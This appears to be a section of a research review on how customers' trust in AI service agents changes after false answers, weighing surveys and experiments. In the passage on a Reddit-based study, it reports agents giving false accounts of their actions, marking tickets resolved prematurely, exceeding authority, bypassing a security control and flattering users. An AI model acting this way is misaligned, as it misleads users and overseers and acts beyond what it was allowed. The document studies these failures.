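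Participants could also abandon the system more easily than many customers can. In the forecasting experiments, they could avoid the model with one click, but a stranded traveller may have nobody else to ask.

Stated trust is a poor substitute for later behaviour, and the gap between them probably varies by setting. In the meta-analysis that MIT Sloan describes, people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Asking customers whether they would return after a bad experience has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure whether they do return. The field experiment at Alibaba involved real customers, but it recorded ratings and repeat contacts rather than trust.

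An operator could run a better experiment without deliberately misleading anyone. When it discovers that its agent has given a customer a false answer, it could randomly assign either the agent or an employee to give the correction, then record whether the customer uses the agent for their next request. This would need far more people than the laboratory studies. If 60% of customers normally used the agent again, detecting a fall to 55% with 80% probability would take about 1,500 customers in each group, compared with about 34 in Sen and Lee's study.

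## Surveys of users and customers

Surveys can ask customers about their own dealings with companies, but the answers depend on what people remember and intend.

### What customers say about service chatbots

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, calls this a "leaky bucket" problem, because one failed conversation can put a customer off even if the chatbot later improves.

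A "negative experience" could mean a false answer, a correct refusal of a refund, or ten minutes spent looking for a way to reach a person. Gartner doesn't say whether the respondents had had such an experience or were only imagining one. It also gives no comparable figure for phone calls, so some of the reluctance may have little to do with chatbots.

In the same survey, 49% said they would have accepted help from a chatbot if the company had offered it, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. Keller blames bad past experiences for the gap. A simpler explanation for much of it could be that many companies didn't offer a chatbot. If one company in five offered one and 49% of those companies' customers used it, overall use would be about 10%.

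Customers want to be able to reach a person. In the survey, 87% called this essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service, although 50% said such AI makes their interactions easier. When Gartner asked unwilling customers what might change their minds, they most often chose the ability to switch to a human. That is a good reason to offer the option, but it doesn't show that a handover repairs a bad conversation. On Taobao, customers who reached a worker after a frustration alert still gave low ratings.

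The software company Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. According to *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (Qualtrics, 2025), nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. This was almost four times the rate for AI use in general, so the general rate must have been about 5%.

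"Failure" here means that a customer reported no benefit, whether or not the AI made an error. A customer may report no benefit because the agent correctly refused her a refund, or report that it saved her time because she believed a false answer. The comparison with other uses is also uneven, because people usually choose to use AI for writing or looking things up, but they contact customer service when something has gone wrong, and the company may give them no alternative to the AI.

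Gartner sells advice to managers who run customer service, and Qualtrics sells customer-experience software, including its own AI agents. This probably affects which figures they publicise, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Qualtrics could have reported the same result as more than 80% of users seeing a benefit.

### Trust after a false answer

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey about ChatGPT of people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. The researchers collected 192 responses between December 2024 and January 2025, mainly through their university, LinkedIn and email. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

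These percentages appear to cover all 187 participants who used language models, although only 68% of them said they had encountered a hallucination. Another 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. Among those who had encountered one, the share reporting unchanged trust could be anywhere from about 25%, if everyone in the other two groups reported unchanged trust, to about 72%, if no one in those groups did. The overall result is therefore poor evidence of how people react to a false answer they have noticed.

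The survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, which seems to have reduced the trust of at least two who had not known about the problem. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

In their written answers, about 11% of participants described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on it for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on an important matter they knew nothing about.

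As estimates of accuracy, these answers make little sense, because ChatGPT doesn't become more accurate when less is at stake. As a willingness to depend on it, they are quite reasonable. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a mistake would cost $L$, and checking costs $c$ and always reveals the mistake. Checking is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)L > c$$

If an agent's answer is 90% likely to be right and checking it would take $5 worth of a customer's time, she should accept it without checking when a mistake would cost her $10, because her average loss is only $1. When a mistake could cost her a $600 fare, she should check, even though her opinion of the agent is the same, because her average loss is then $60.

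Ryser and colleagues conclude that people recalibrated their trust instead of losing it. Participants described using ChatGPT more selectively, but the study didn't measure how accurate the answers they received were, so it can't show whether their trust became better calibrated. In the survey, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, but some of them also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically.

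### Failures that people forget

Testers' and researchers' classifications of agent failures include little about agents that should have asked before acting. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) cover these cases better in *Babysitting AI Agents* because they started from users' complaints. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. They excluded cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability, such as when it failed to solve a programming problem.

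Their taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups:

- Misrepresentation: the agent gives a false account of its actions, tools, sources or surroundings.
- Autonomy boundary failure: it exceeds its authority, acts without asking, or asks when it should simply proceed.
- Social norm violation: it flatters the user, gives in to them against the evidence, or sounds too certain.
- Deceptive optimisation: it appears to succeed without achieving what the user wanted, for example by marking support tickets as resolved before customers have confirmed it.
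- Adherence failure: it ignores instructions or departs from an agreed plan.
- Termination and resource failure: it stops too early, runs on without progress, or wastes time and money.
- Exposure of information: it reveals data to someone who shouldn't have it.

In July and August 2026, the researchers gave 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. Each person judged five categories, so only 14 to 17 people judged each category. The table shows some of the failures participants had encountered most often, then the three they had encountered least often.

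| Failure | Participants who had met it |
|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted certainty | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Deceptive optimisation | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 1 of 14 |

These figures are rough because they come from so few people. A result of one in 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The figures also show how many people had ever experienced a failure, not how often, and they leave out leaks that users never discovered.

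Before showing the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apology, although 81% of those who later read a scenario about it recognised it from experience. How often people recalled a type of failure unprompted had almost no correlation with how many recognised it (−0.06). An airline that asks customers an open question such as "What went wrong?" could therefore miss its agent's most common faults. But a vivid scenario may wrongly persuade people that something similar once happened to them.

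On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and their willingness to delegate in future was 0.87 points higher. Familiarity may make failures less frightening, and some participants had found practical ways to deal with them. But the result doesn't show that experiencing failures makes people more forgiving, because the researchers recruited frequent users, and anyone who had stopped using agents after a failure was unlikely to take part.

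The most common long-term remedy people proposed was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of the total. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check its work themselves after it misrepresented what it had done. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the task by hand, and still rated the failure as only slightly serious.

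Most participants worked in software or research and could control their own agents. An airline's customer can't rewrite the system prompt or remove the refund tool, but she can check the answer, ask to speak to a person or leave.

### Why users stop correcting an agent

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Eleven regularly used conversational agents for complex work, while the other five, who included school teachers and retired people, used them for simpler things. The researchers identified four barriers to useful feedback:

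- Common ground: the agent loses track of the goal, and restating it doesn't help. Ten of the 16 had experienced this loss of context.
- Verifiability: the agent invents things, and checking them takes so much effort that some users rely on a "gut check" or simply copy the answer.
- Communication: users know that something is wrong but can't explain it, and the agent rarely asks what they mean.
- Informativeness: the agent does too much or too little, and users respond with corrections that are too brief to help.

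Some users gave up quickly. One stopped giving feedback if the agent got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Others started a new chat, tried a different model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. Several of the less experienced users didn't know they could correct an agent.

The interview study is too small to show how common each barrier is, but it explains why a customer's silence is hard to interpret. She may have received her answer, lost patience, or been unable to say what was wrong. In a second study with 20 people, Sharma and colleagues found that an interface designed to reduce these barriers led users to give more and better feedback. An airline could try something similar by having its agent state which booking and rule it is using, so that the customer can correct either one if it is wrong.

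Complaints after the conversation are also an unreliable guide to failures. In the Qualtrics survey, only 29% of consumers said they told the company directly about a bad experience of any kind, down 7.5 percentage points since 2021.

### Is public trust rising or falling?

The best available trend comes from a university that doesn't sell customer-service software. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked American adults in April 2025 how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Quinnipiac University repeated the question in March 2026:

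| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

Trust was low and barely changed. The 2026 poll covered 1,397 people and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the increase in "hardly ever" answers could easily be due to chance. The headline of The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* is misleading, since the article describes the trust figures as virtually unchanged. Over the same period, the share of people using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%.

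The findings on use and trust are compatible, although one of the university's professors called the contrast between them a striking contradiction. People can use AI for a starting point and then check the answer, or use it because nothing else is as quick. Average trust may also have stayed flat because opposite changes cancelled out, such as growing trust among new users and falling trust among people who had noticed more errors. If AI systems became more accurate during the year, unchanged trust could mean that people are now too sceptical, or that they were too trusting before.

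Use has also grown elsewhere. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes surveys of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, while 50% of those who had seen AI-generated search answers said they trusted those answers. These levels differ from each other and from Quinnipiac's 21% partly because the surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend, which would require repeating the same question.

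None of these poll questions is about a company's service agent. Someone who distrusts AI-written medical information might still let an airline's AI agent change her seat, so the polls are weak evidence of whether customers trust such agents more or less than they did a year ago.

### Intentions, memories and actual use

Whether customers use a chatbot depends on much besides their stated intentions. A customer who tells Gartner she would never try a chatbot again may later have no choice, like the stranded traveller, and one who says she is willing may never see the chat button. According to Gartner, use of company chatbots has been statistically unchanged since 2022. New users may be replacing those who leave, people may be returning despite what they say, or bad experiences may be rare. The 27% figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

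Not using a chatbot is also poor evidence of distrust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half never used chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited concerns about privacy or accuracy.

Surveys can also miss failures, because people forget ordinary ones and never knew about others. The Reuters Institute warns that recall can be flawed, that people may give answers they think sound respectable, and that its results may conflict with tracked behaviour. People may exaggerate how much they check an AI's answers, because checking sounds responsible.

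Even if customers remembered their conversations perfectly, a survey would not isolate the effect of one failure on trust. Suppose an airline finds that customers who remember a wrong answer rate their trust in its agent at 4 out of 7 on average, while everyone else averages 5. The error may have lowered their trust by a point, or their low trust may have come first, since distrustful customers may check more answers and so discover more errors. Frequent users may skew the comparison the other way, because they encounter more errors but may keep using the agent because they trust it. The group averaging 5 also includes customers who received a false answer and believed it.

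Surveying the same customers before and after a failure would help, but other things change in the meantime. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that the public relations firm Edelman found a 3-point fall in trust in technology companies going into 2026. Trust in nearly every other kind of institution fell too, so trust in an airline's agent could fall even if the agent performed no worse.

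An operator's own mistake sometimes allows a better comparison. Suppose an airline leaves an outdated baggage page online for a week, and its agent gives everyone who asks the wrong allowance. The airline could send each of these customers a correction, then survey them and the customers who asked the same question the week before. The two groups should be similar, because customers' trust in the agent doesn't determine which week they ask. If the customers who got the wrong answer trust the agent less, the error and its correction are the likely cause, unless a strike or a price rise happened in the same week.
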